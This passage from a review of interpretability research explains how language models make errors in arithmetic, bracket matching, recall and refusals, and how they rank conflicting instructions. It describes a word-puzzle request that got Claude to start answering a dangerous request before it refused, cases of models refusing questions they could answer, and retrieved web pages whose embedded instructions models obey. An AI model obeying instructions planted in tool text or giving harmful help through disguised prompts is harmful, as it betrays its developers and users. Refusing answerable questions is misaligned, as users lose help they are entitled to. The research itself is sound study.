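| Ask about 173.8 and 173.11 | Fewer errors | About as many errors | About as many errors |
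| Say that the numbers are decimals | Some errors remain | Errors remain | Errors disappear |
| Look for the correct comparison in failing runs | Present | Absent | May be absent |

For the last test, researchers would need a probe trained on pairs in which the larger number is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, and comes first half the time. Otherwise, the probe could learn length or position instead of size. If the probe found the right answer, they would still have to show that this answer affects the model's output. Zeroing the suspected neurons should then lower the score of "11" after "9." without lowering the score of "8" or making the model worse at pairs such as 9.2 and 9.75.

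Sandoval's five pairs are evidence against the simplest versions of these explanations. In 8.7 and 8.12, as in 9.8 and 9.11, the digits after the point form a larger whole number in the smaller decimal. Both 8.12 and 9.11 can also be a date, a Bible verse or a version number. Yet the model got only the 9.8 and 9.11 comparison wrong. Five pairs in one format are far too few to settle the matter, but any explanation has to account for the comparisons the model gets right as well as the one it gets wrong.

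## Partial rules and unreliable components in arithmetic and bracket matching

Researchers who have examined how models do short calculations have mostly found a collection of partial rules that produces both the right answers and the wrong ones. People sometimes explain the wrong answers by saying that heuristics override the proper algorithm, but this would be a case of competition only if the model contained an algorithm that gave the right answer when the heuristics were inactive.

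### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

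Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. One in layer 30 responds when the two numbers are equal, and raises the score of "0". Others respond to a remainder, such as results divisible by 8, or to a digit pattern, such as a 6 in the tens place. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

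To see how such rules can add up to an answer, take 36 + 59 and suppose that three of them apply, with invented strengths:

- The result is between 90 and 120 (adds 1.0 to every number in that range).
- The result ends in 5 (adds 1.2).
- The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 (adds 0.8).

| Candidate | Range | Last digit | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
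| 105 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 65 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 98 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 85 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but only 95 fits all three. If the remainder neuron fails to respond to this sum, then 95, 105 and 115 tie at 2.2, and a small contribution from elsewhere in the model can make the answer 105. The same two rules support both 95 and 105, so removing them would lower both scores equally. The model can therefore make this mistake without a separate mechanism for 105 beating an algorithm for 95.

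### Evidence from removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested their account by zeroing all the neurons that follow one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. Most answers were still correct, as expected if each rule contributes only a little.

Then, for each problem, they worked out which rules should apply and removed neurons that follow those rules. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. This is good evidence that the rules matter, because the researchers chose the neurons by what those neurons respond to.

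The same test also helps show whether the model has a general algorithm that other mechanisms could override, as small networks do partway through learning modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues ran it on saved copies of Pythia 6.9B from 23,000 training steps onwards. In every copy, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. An algorithm that did not depend on those neurons should still have produced some correct answers, so there was no sign of one. The test could not rule out an algorithm that shared those neurons, since removing them would have disabled it too.

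Nikankin and colleagues have weaker evidence about errors. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. More rules applied to the problems it got wrong, the opposite of what they expected. But the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was lower on those problems, so they attribute the errors to too little support for the right answer. The difference was small, and they measured only the right answer's score. Explaining why the model prefers 105 to the right answer, 95, also requires measuring what raised the score of 105.

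### Two routes to one sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, appears to add 36 and 59 along two parallel routes. The first approximates the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The second finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". The model answers 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

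Neither route could determine the answer alone, so they don't meet the definition of rival mechanisms. The model combines their outputs, and a fault in one produces a characteristic error. For example, if the rough estimate were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85 rather than 95.

When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That description is not evidence that the model was using the school method and another mechanism overrode it.

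Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified procedure in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that these models represent a number *a* partly along a line and partly on four circles:

a → (cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each circle works like a clock face whose hand makes a full turn every T numbers. On the T = 10 circle, the number 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Adding the two gives one and a half turns, so the hand points at 5, the last digit of the sum. On the T = 100 circle, the hand moves 0.36 and then 0.59 of a turn, and ends at 95.

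Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use several circles because their representations are noisy. If the hand for T = 100 were perfectly precise, the other circles would be unnecessary. They tested the simplest alternative, a straight line, by adding numbers along the line that best fit GPT-J's representations. The fit was almost perfect, but for sums below 100 this method gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J.

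Activation patching supports the account. Replacing GPT-J's actual representation of a number with the fitted one preserved most of its effect on the answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles. The fit was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and they acknowledge that this may be one of several methods the models use.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and it could do so by using the circle for T = 10. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as part of a wider set of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat them as parts of one algorithm. In both accounts, the parts normally support the same answer.

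### Errors of exactly ten

GPT-J got 19.5 percent of sums of two numbers below 100 wrong. Among its wrong answers that were numbers, 46 percent were exactly ten too low and 28 percent exactly ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when the answer was ten too low, the last digits of the two numbers were not significantly more likely to add up to more than ten than in other cases. This is evidence against the idea that the low answers came from failing to carry.

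They suggest instead that the error arises when the model turns its representation of the sum into scores (logits). The final logits rise and fall with a period of ten, so when the right answer is 95, both 85 and 105 also score highly. The logits also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers that are ten too low are more common than answers that are ten too high.

Part of what raises the score of 85 is the same last-digit computation that raises the score of 95, so it cancels out in D = r − w + b, where one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. The general preference for smaller numbers belongs in b. It can decide the answer when the two scores are close, although it involves no computation about the sum.

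### Closing brackets

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, make a case for something closer to competition in a task that looks even easier. In Python code, every opening bracket needs a closing one, so "print(str(str(454" should be followed by three closing brackets. The models they tested have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so each model has to choose the right token. All seven models were almost perfect with one or two brackets, but not with more:

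| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to find which of the four bracket tokens each attention head and neuron favoured. They call a component's mechanism "sound" if it favoured the right token at least 70 percent of the time in more than one of the four tasks. Few components qualified. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 were reliable in one task, six in two, and only one in all four. That head, L30H0 (layer 30, head 0), was right almost 100 percent of the time, while the whole model averaged 96 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the head's advantage, because the head only had to rank four tokens correctly, while the model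 chooses from its whole vocabulary.

Many components also support several answers at once. For example, one CodeLlama neuron promotes the three-bracket and four-bracket tokens together, so it can't help the model choose between them. Rai and colleagues conclude that models make errors when faulty mechanisms "overshadow" sound ones.

A method called RASteer tries to repair the errors by ranking components by reliability and multiplying the outputs of the highest-ranked ones by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent with both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100 percent on every task, except GPT-2 small with four brackets. Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general programming ability. On the coding test HumanEval, CodeLlama fell from 30.5 to 29.9 percent,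 while Llama 2 rose from 11.6 to 17.1 percent.

These repairs are good evidence that GPT-2 XL had some ability to do the task even when it failed. RASteer only amplifies what the heads already contribute, so it doesn't bring in an answer from another run. The same heads, strengthened by the same factor, must also produce four different answers. A general preference for longer runs of brackets couldn't do that unless something in the model already distinguished the four cases.

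The claim about faulty mechanisms is less well supported. In this study, "faulty" covers any component that isn't reliable enough, whatever it computes. This is close to sorting components by the answers they favour, which can split any model's components into two opposing groups. Strengthening the reliable heads also doesn't identify what had been outweighing them. It could have been a mechanism that consistently produces too few brackets, or many small, unrelated contributions.

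### Does L30H0 count brackets?

Rai and colleagues chose L30H0 as the best of about a thousand heads, using prompts that all follow one template. Each prompt contains a comment, a number and then "print(" followed by up to three repetitions of "str(". Within a task, only the number varies, and it doesn't affect the answer. Testing a head on hundreds of these prompts is therefore not very different from testing it on four, one from each task.

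A perfect score on one template is much weaker evidence than it seems, because a head could get one by chance. If a head favoured one of the four tokens at random in each task, it would be right in all four with a probability of (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, so about four of 1,024 such heads would have a perfect score. This estimate is crude, because real heads don't behave randomly and many probably favour the same token throughout.

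L30H0 is also one of the most reliable heads in Llama 2 7B, which is some evidence that the head's record isn't just luck. But Meta built CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further, so this isn't independent confirmation.

The head's attention pattern raises another doubt. Rai and colleagues report that L30H0 attends mainly to the first function name that still needs closing, which here is "print". Models process text from left to right, so the state at "print" can't contain the number of brackets that come after it. Information about the number must enter through how strongly the head attends to "print", or through its weaker attention to other words. In this template, every extra bracket also adds another "str" and makes the prompt longer, so the head could be responding to either of these instead of to the brackets.

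Better prompts could separate the possibilities. "print(abs(int(454" needs three closing brackets but contains no "str". "print(str(len(str(454)" has four opening brackets but needs only three more closing ones, because one is already closed. Longer function names would vary the length without changing the number of brackets. If L30H0 still favoured the right token in all these cases, we could fairly say that its output tracks unclosed brackets.

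Even then, the head might only pass on a count computed by earlier layers. Copying its output from a three-bracket prompt into a two-bracket one would show whether that output affects the answer, but finding the mechanism that counts would require tracing the head's inputs.

### Repairs that don't single out a cause

Results from Pythia 6.9B show that a successful repair can reveal little about which heads matter. Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, the usual way to look for a circuit. The two rankings shared one important head. Strengthening that head alone didn't help, but strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four other heads raised accuracy with four brackets from 83 percent to about 100 percent, a modest gain.

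Rai and colleagues see this as a sign that the model has several useful mechanisms that do the same job. That may be right, but both sets might instead have had some less specific effect that changed the output when token scores were close. If adding a constant to the score of the four-bracket token also closed Pythia's gap without hurting performance on the other tasks, we would learn little about counting from the repair.

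GPT-2 small is also hard for the theory to explain. RASteer repairs GPT-2 medium but not GPT-2 small, even though each model has one head that is reliable with four brackets and their best heads are about equally reliable overall. Rai and colleagues looked for a difference that would explain this and didn't find one.

They also tried RASteer on arithmetic, strengthening 30 heads:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
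|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 17.5 → 17.5% | 19.7 → 23.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.4 → 31.7% | 0 → 2.5% | 14.4 → 34.7% | 19.9 → 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3 → 84.3% | 87.9 → 88.0% | 74.1 → 80.1% | 78.2 → 79.9% |

Pythia's gain in multiplication is the largest, but the choice of problems may account for some of it. Both numbers and their product had to be between 0 and 500. If the researchers picked evenly among such pairs, nearly half the problems would involve multiplying by 0 or 1. A change that made Pythia more likely to answer "0" or to repeat one of the numbers would raise its score without improving its multiplication. Results for problems without 0 or 1 would show whether this happened.

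GPT-2 XL's scores of zero in addition and subtraction are consistent with it having no working method to strengthen, but the ranking may also have missed the right components. On bracket matching, the same model went from 0 to about 100 percent, so equal starting scores can result from very different failures.

### One direction for recall and reasoning

Heuristics and algorithms also come up in a broader claim, that models sometimes recall an answer when they should reason it out. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a feature that controls this choice. They averaged a model's internal state over questions that call for reasoning, did the same for questions that call for recall, and subtracted:

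r = average state on reasoning questions − average state on recall questions

new state = old state + α · r

A positive α pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative one towards recall. Tuning α separately for each kind of question improved most scores. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, rising from 29.2 to 44.7 percent on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 37.5 to 50.1 percent on the recall questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 8B rose from 49.0 to 53.1 percent, while Mistral 7B rose only from 35.1 to 36.2 percent.

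In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B answered correctly by recall and incorrectly by reasoning, the reverse of the usual account of shortcuts. Asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, the model reasoned that it would travel at a quarter of the original speed. When pushed towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same.

That question was one of 184 that Llama 3 8B got wrong while its state lay on the unexpected side, such as the reasoning side for a recall question. Moving the state to the other side raised accuracy on these questions from 0 to 21 percent. Accuracy could only rise from 0, and some of the gain could come from chance. MMLU-Pro questions typically have ten options, so choosing at random among the other nine would be right 11 percent of the time. The model did about twice as well as that, which is some evidence of a real effect,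 but it still got most of the questions wrong.

The direction may also partly reflect the subject of a question. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) built a similar direction for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, using 400 questions. It separated reasoning questions from factual ones with 99.75 percent accuracy, but a classifier given only the words in the questions reached 96 percent. Nabi then compared the model with a version further trained with reinforcement learning. A single direction still separated the questions perfectly in the new version, but its average cosine with the old direction was only 0.453. A repair tuned on one version of a model may therefore not work on the next.

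In a talk on their research, Jin and Harrasse place Hong and colleagues' study under "competing mechanisms". The steering results show that the direction affects answers, but not that separate recall and reasoning mechanisms both ran on the same question and favoured different answers. The direction could equally be a setting that determines which kind of processing the model uses, like the one that switches Llama 3.1 8B between answering from the prompt and answering from memory.

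### One strong rival or many weak votes

The same wrong answer can come from one strong competing mechanism or from many weak contributions. Suppose D is −0.3 in two models. In the first, recall adds 4.0 to the right answer's lead and copying subtracts 4.3. In the second, ten components add 0.4 each and 43 subtract 0.1 each.

| Change | One strong rival | Many weak votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | −0.3 |
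| Remove the largest opposing component or mechanism | +4.0 | −0.2 |
| Strengthen everything on the right side by 10 percent | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Strengthening the components that favor the correct answer fixes errors whether they come from one strong competing component or many weak ones, so RASteer's success doesn't distinguish between the two. Removing the competing components one at a time is more informative, provided that researchers check for self-repair. One removal should have a large effect if there is a single strong competitor, while many removals should each have a small effect if there are many weak ones.

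If one mechanism causes the error, weakening it on the inputs where it misleads the model may be enough, but when many components each contribute weakly, there is no single mechanism to weaken. Strengthening reliable components can help if the same ones are reliable on every input, as the chosen heads were on the bracket template. In arithmetic, the useful rules change from one sum to the next, and a rule that supports 95 may support 105 equally, so a fixed set of multipliers is poorly suited to the task. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to how developers design and train models.

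## Declining to answer and recognising a name

A model that lacks a fact can still respond well by saying it doesn't know. Declining to answer is a separate ability from recalling facts, and it can fail in its own ways. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how it works in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLP blocks using 30 million features, only a few of which are active on any one prompt. From this network they drew graphs of how the active features influence one another and the output. Because the graphs describe the second network rather than Claude, they checked them by changing the same features in Claude. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they describe come from these successes.

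### Declining by default

Michael Batkin is not a known sportsman. When Claude continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". Training on ordinary text encourages guesses like this, because the name of a sport nearly always follows those words. But when a user asks which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

In the conversation, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and an assistant activate this group directly, so Claude seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group. The unfamiliar-name features also seem to be on by default, since a general feature for first names helps to activate them. Another pathway responds to the topic of sport and raises the scores of various sports, but the apology still scores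 higher.

If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The Jordan features also raise the score of "basketball", and Claude gives that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, which asked for a one-word answer, Claude sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

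### The paper Karpathy didn't write

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer when asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study.

None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question was active for Batson. Activating them made Claude invent a paper, and the effect grew as the researchers increased the activation. For Karpathy, several of these features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited them strongly, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually Claude declined. Claude had apparently treated the familiar name as a sign that it could answer the question.

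Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that

lead of declining = push to decline − inhibition from recognising the name − push to answer

| Name | Push to decline | Inhibition | Push to answer | Lead of declining | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 5 | 0 | 3 | +2 | Declines |
| Jordan | 4 | 4 | 6 | −6 | "Basketball" |
| Karpathy | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | Invents an answer |

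Name recognition is only half as strong for Karpathy as for Jordan, but it is still strong enough to make the model answer. If recognition of Karpathy's name were cut by more than half, the model would decline.

The Karpathy answer contains two different failures. Claude produced no title that Karpathy had written, so the correct title apparently had no support in a competition between titles. Claude also had a mechanism for declining to answer, but a competing mechanism overrode it. Simhi and colleagues divide errors into those due to ignorance and those made despite knowledge. Their classification would put this answer under ignorance and overlook the second failure.

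The two failures also need different repairs. Weakening recognition makes the model admit it doesn't know, but getting a correct title probably requires more training or a search for Karpathy's papers. Rewording the question might also work if the model has stored a title that the original wording doesn't trigger, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report trying this. A test that gives credit only for correct titles would score the invented paper and the admission the same.

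Declining to answer nearly meets the definition of competition. The researchers labelled the features by the texts that activate them, and changing the balance between declining and recognition changed the response in both directions. But recognition prevails by suppressing the features for declining before the model computes its final scores. A list of logit contributions might therefore show little support for declining and wrongly suggest that the model lacks this ability.

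Lindsey and colleagues point out gaps in the evidence. The interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question didn't make Claude decline, although their account suggests it should. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so the graphs don't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

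### Unknown names in Gemma

A few months before the Claude study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in smaller, open models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They left out the rest.

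Next, they read the model's state at the last token of each name through a sparse autoencoder, and scored every feature:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that responded to every unknown name and no known one would score 1. They took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. This favours features that work for all four kinds. The chosen feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" but not to "Michael Jordan" or "12 Angry Men". They found a matching feature for known names by reversing the subtraction.

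Adding the "unknown" direction to the state made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Altering the weights so that no component could write along this direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

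The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the later training used an existing mechanism for recognising names.

They also found that recognition affects recall. Certain attention heads carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name reduced their attention to it, while adding the "known" direction increased it. So the signal that makes a model decline may also weaken recall of the facts it would need to answer. If so, declining and recall are not independent mechanisms, and a refusal after steering could come partly from weakened recall.

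### Turning a feature up too far

Steering can push a feature well beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. Che and Li (2026) checked whether this mattered for the two Gemma features in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* They first confirmed the original findings. The features distinguished known from unknown names, and strong steering with the "unknown" feature raised refusals from 33 to 79 percent.

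They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high value within its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it to the value reached by the original steering raised refusals by 12 points.

Che and Li also paired 148 questions about known names with similar ones about unknown names. The model declined the unknown ones more often, by 27.7 percentage points. If a feature carries this difference, copying its value from the unknown name to the known one should reproduce it:

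share reproduced = rise in refusals after copying / natural difference in refusals

The "unknown" feature's share was 0.12, or about 3 of the 28 points, and the "known" feature's share was 0.05. Neither was distinguishable from zero.

Another test used questions about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the model's whole state at the common name into the run with the rare name recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none. The state at the name evidently contains the information needed to answer, but this feature carries little of it.

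Che and Li had more success in one respect with a broader direction, the difference between a model's average states on unknown and known names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction reproduced 89 percent of the natural difference in refusals, but removing it eliminated only 7 percent. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27 percent and removal eliminated 61 percent. One would expect Llama's pattern if several components carried the same information, though self-repair could also have hidden part of the effect of removal.

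These results weaken the claim that a single feature determines whether Gemma answers, but not the idea that recognising a name affects whether it does. They are also a reason to be cautious about the findings on Claude, because those interventions had to be unusually strong too.

### Detecting a strange name and answering anyway

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied twelve newer models using real and invented Polish names. Probes could distinguish real names from invented ones in every model family, but only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer. Qwen3-14B answered confidently throughout, although even for the most popular tenth of the real names, only 16 percent of its answers were right.

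In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka changed the refusal rate by adding or subtracting a familiarity direction in one layer. Refusals rose from 24 to 100 percent for well-known names and fell from 73 percent to zero for unknown ones. Without steering, the model declined questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those whose names registered as less familiar. But Qwen3-14B may detect that a name is strange and still invent an answer because it has no working mechanism for turning that detection into a refusal, rather than because another mechanism overrode the refusal.

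*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among models asked about people. Some often declined when the person was little known, while others always produced a confident biography.

Detecting an invented name can even work against declining to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examines questions about invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A direction in the model's state perfectly separated fake names from real ones, yet it lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal. Removing this direction hardly changed the model's prediction, which was a fragment of the invented name.

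*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports several features for the polite, apologetic style of refusals, but none for confabulation. The Claude account doesn't require one, because a model that has stopped declining can invent an answer using the same mechanisms that produce true ones. The autoencoder could also have missed such a feature.

### Declining despite having the facts

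The opposite error occurs when a model declines to answer although it has the information. Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce found an example in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which declined to describe Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, even though related neurons were active. When they weakened neurons associated with not knowing, the model gave the information.

Here the model had the facts but didn't give them because its tendency to decline was stronger. In the Karpathy case, it answered when declining would have been better. An intervention that always weakens the tendency to decline would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

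Accurate details about Carlini are much better evidence of hidden knowledge than a fluent description, because weakening a "don't know" neuron can't supply them. Fluency alone isn't enough, since Claude also named a sport for Batkin once the researchers had suppressed its tendency to decline. As a control, researchers could weaken the same neurons and ask about an invented person, to see how often the model makes up an equally confident answer.

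### A harmful request that went unrecognised

Models also decline dangerous requests, and here too a failure can have more than one cause. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that asked for dangerous instructions but hid their subject in a word puzzle. Claude solved the puzzle and began to comply, then refused after one sentence.

In the graph, separate features each promoted a piece of the hidden word, and Claude assembled the word in its output without first representing what it meant. The features that normally lead to a refusal therefore had nothing to activate them at that stage. This suggests that Claude initially failed to refuse because it had not recognised the danger, rather than because something had overridden its refusal.

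Even once the word was written out, those features were only weakly active. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that Claude had not connected the dangerous subject with the request for instructions. Activating features for the subject alone never made refusal the most likely response. When they strongly activated a feature representing the subject and the request together, Claude could refuse immediately, so the ability to refuse was present but the input had not triggered it.

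Competition began later, as Claude started to comply. Its own words restated the request plainly, and the features for a dangerous request became active. Refusing then competed with finishing the sentence, and at first had a probability of only about 5 percent. Claude finished the sentence before it refused.

To confirm that the start of a new sentence had allowed Claude to refuse, the researchers switched off features that mark a new sentence. Claude still refused, but more directly, when they held the attention patterns fixed, and it kept complying when they let the patterns change. The sentence boundary therefore seems to affect refusal through changes in attention that the graphs don't show.

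### Are hallucinations a conflict between two pathways?

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) make the more general claim that hallucinations result from a conflict between an associative pathway, which follows common word associations, and a contextual pathway, which works out what words mean in a particular prompt. In one of their examples, a model reads that someone at a concert sees a bass. Asked whether the bass is a fish, the model answers "yes". On their account, the usual association between "bass" and "fish" overpowers the clue from "concert".

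They combine several interpretability methods to draw a network of the concepts behind each answer, and then calculate

DSS = strength of the correct contextual pathways / strength of all active pathways

Distributional semantics strength (DSS) is the correct pathways' share of the combined strength of the correct and misleading pathways. If the correct pathways have a strength of 2 and the misleading ones 3, DSS is 2/5, or 0.4. Bhatia and colleagues compared models' average DSS with their hallucination rates and found a correlation of −0.863, so models with lower scores tended to hallucinate more.

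This correlation is weak evidence for two pathways. The score sorts connections by the reading they support, which can produce two sides even in a model with only one mechanism, as in the restaurant-review program. According to the paper, the strength of the connections behind an answer directly affects that answer's probability, so a low score is almost another measure of the model's preference for the wrong answer.

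The paper also compares its explanations with those of other methods on models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters, and its own score highest for faithfulness. But these scores measure whether an explanation cites influential words and reaches the correct conclusion, not whether the model contains two separable pathways. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the pathways and call their account a "testable hypothesis".

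The Karpathy example shows why the hypothesis can't cover every hallucination. Claude seems to have chosen the title by association, since both Karpathy and the paper are well known in deep learning. But there is no sign that a contextual pathway had produced the title of one of his own papers and lost. Instead, the mechanism for declining to answer lost, and that mechanism doesn't compute a title.

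The bass example is a better candidate and fairly easy to test. Researchers could use other ambiguous words to identify the suspected associative pathway, then weaken it and ask the model about the bass at the concert. The answer should change to "no". They should also ask about a bass at a fish market, where the answer should stay "yes" unless the intervention has merely biased the model towards "no".

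## Conflicting instructions from the system, the user and inserted text

Whether a model should rely on its prompt or its memory often depends on what the user wants. When two instructions in the prompt conflict, developers usually have a rule about which one the model should follow, so mistakes are easier to identify.

A deployed model receives text from several sources. The application's developer writes a system prompt with general instructions, and the user writes messages. If the model can search the web or read files, tools add web pages, emails and documents. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each message starts and what kind it is, but the same attention heads process everything, and they can move information from a web page as easily as from the system prompt.

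*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models should rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above text from tools. A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car sales assistant should switch to Spanish if a customer asks. If the instructions clash, the model should ignore the lower-ranked one, or refuse if it can't proceed. For training, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore.

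Suppose a user asks when a museum opens and wants the answer in English. The system prompt requires French, and a web page the model retrieves contains an instruction to use capital letters.

| Answer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Le musée ouvre à 9 heures. | The model followed the hierarchy |
| The museum opens at 9. | The user's instruction beat the system prompt's |
| LE MUSÉE OUVRE À 9 HEURES. | The model obeyed the page |

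The page's instruction to use capital letters doesn't have to override another instruction, because neither the developer nor the user mentioned capitals. To follow it, the model only has to treat the page as a source of instructions instead of information.

### How often the higher-ranked instruction wins

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as English versus French or capitals versus lower case. They put one requirement in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. When given only one requirement, the six models they tested met it 75 to 91 percent of the time. When two requirements conflicted, the models followed the one in the system prompt only 10 to 46 percent of the time on average.

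To find out what decided the outcome instead, Geng and colleagues put both requirements in the user's message. All six models preferred lower case to capitals, answers of at least ten sentences to very short ones, and leaving out certain keywords to including them. Models also respond to rank expressed in ordinary language. Zeng (2025) reports in *Who is In Charge?* that they strongly favour an instruction that the prompt attributes to a chief executive or a large majority.

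The models could often apply a ranking when the prompt stated it. After Geng and colleagues labelled the two requirements and told the models to prioritize the first over the second, Llama 3.1 70B followed the higher-ranked one 80 percent of the time, up from 14 percent. But because the prompt supplied the ranking, this result doesn't show that the model can work out rank from the type of message.

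The user's instruction also comes later in the prompt, so a model that simply favours the latest instruction would seem to ignore rank. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for this by measuring

effect of the system prompt = share of answers that follow an instruction in the system prompt − share that follow it when both instructions are in the user's message

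One study tested eight models on 41 harmless conflicts, such as whether to use bulleted or numbered lists. Gemma 4 31B was 45 percentage points more likely to follow an instruction when it came from the system prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B was 29 points less likely. A model that treated the system and user messages identically should show a difference close to zero, so Llama seems to distinguish them, though its result could also reflect the extra distance or formatting between them.

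Gemma 3 27B scored +2. Its chat format has no separate system message and adds the developer's text to the user's message, so the model has no marker from which to learn how the developer's instructions rank against the user's.

Many newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which scored from 33 to 98 percent overall. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user 85 percent of the time, but followed the user over text from tools only 70 percent of the time. Several models resisted inserted requests for unauthorised actions better than inserted requests to change the answer's language or facts. A model that ranked instructions only by source would ignore both kinds, so these models may be relying partly on recognising suspicious requests.

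### Does rank affect the outcome?

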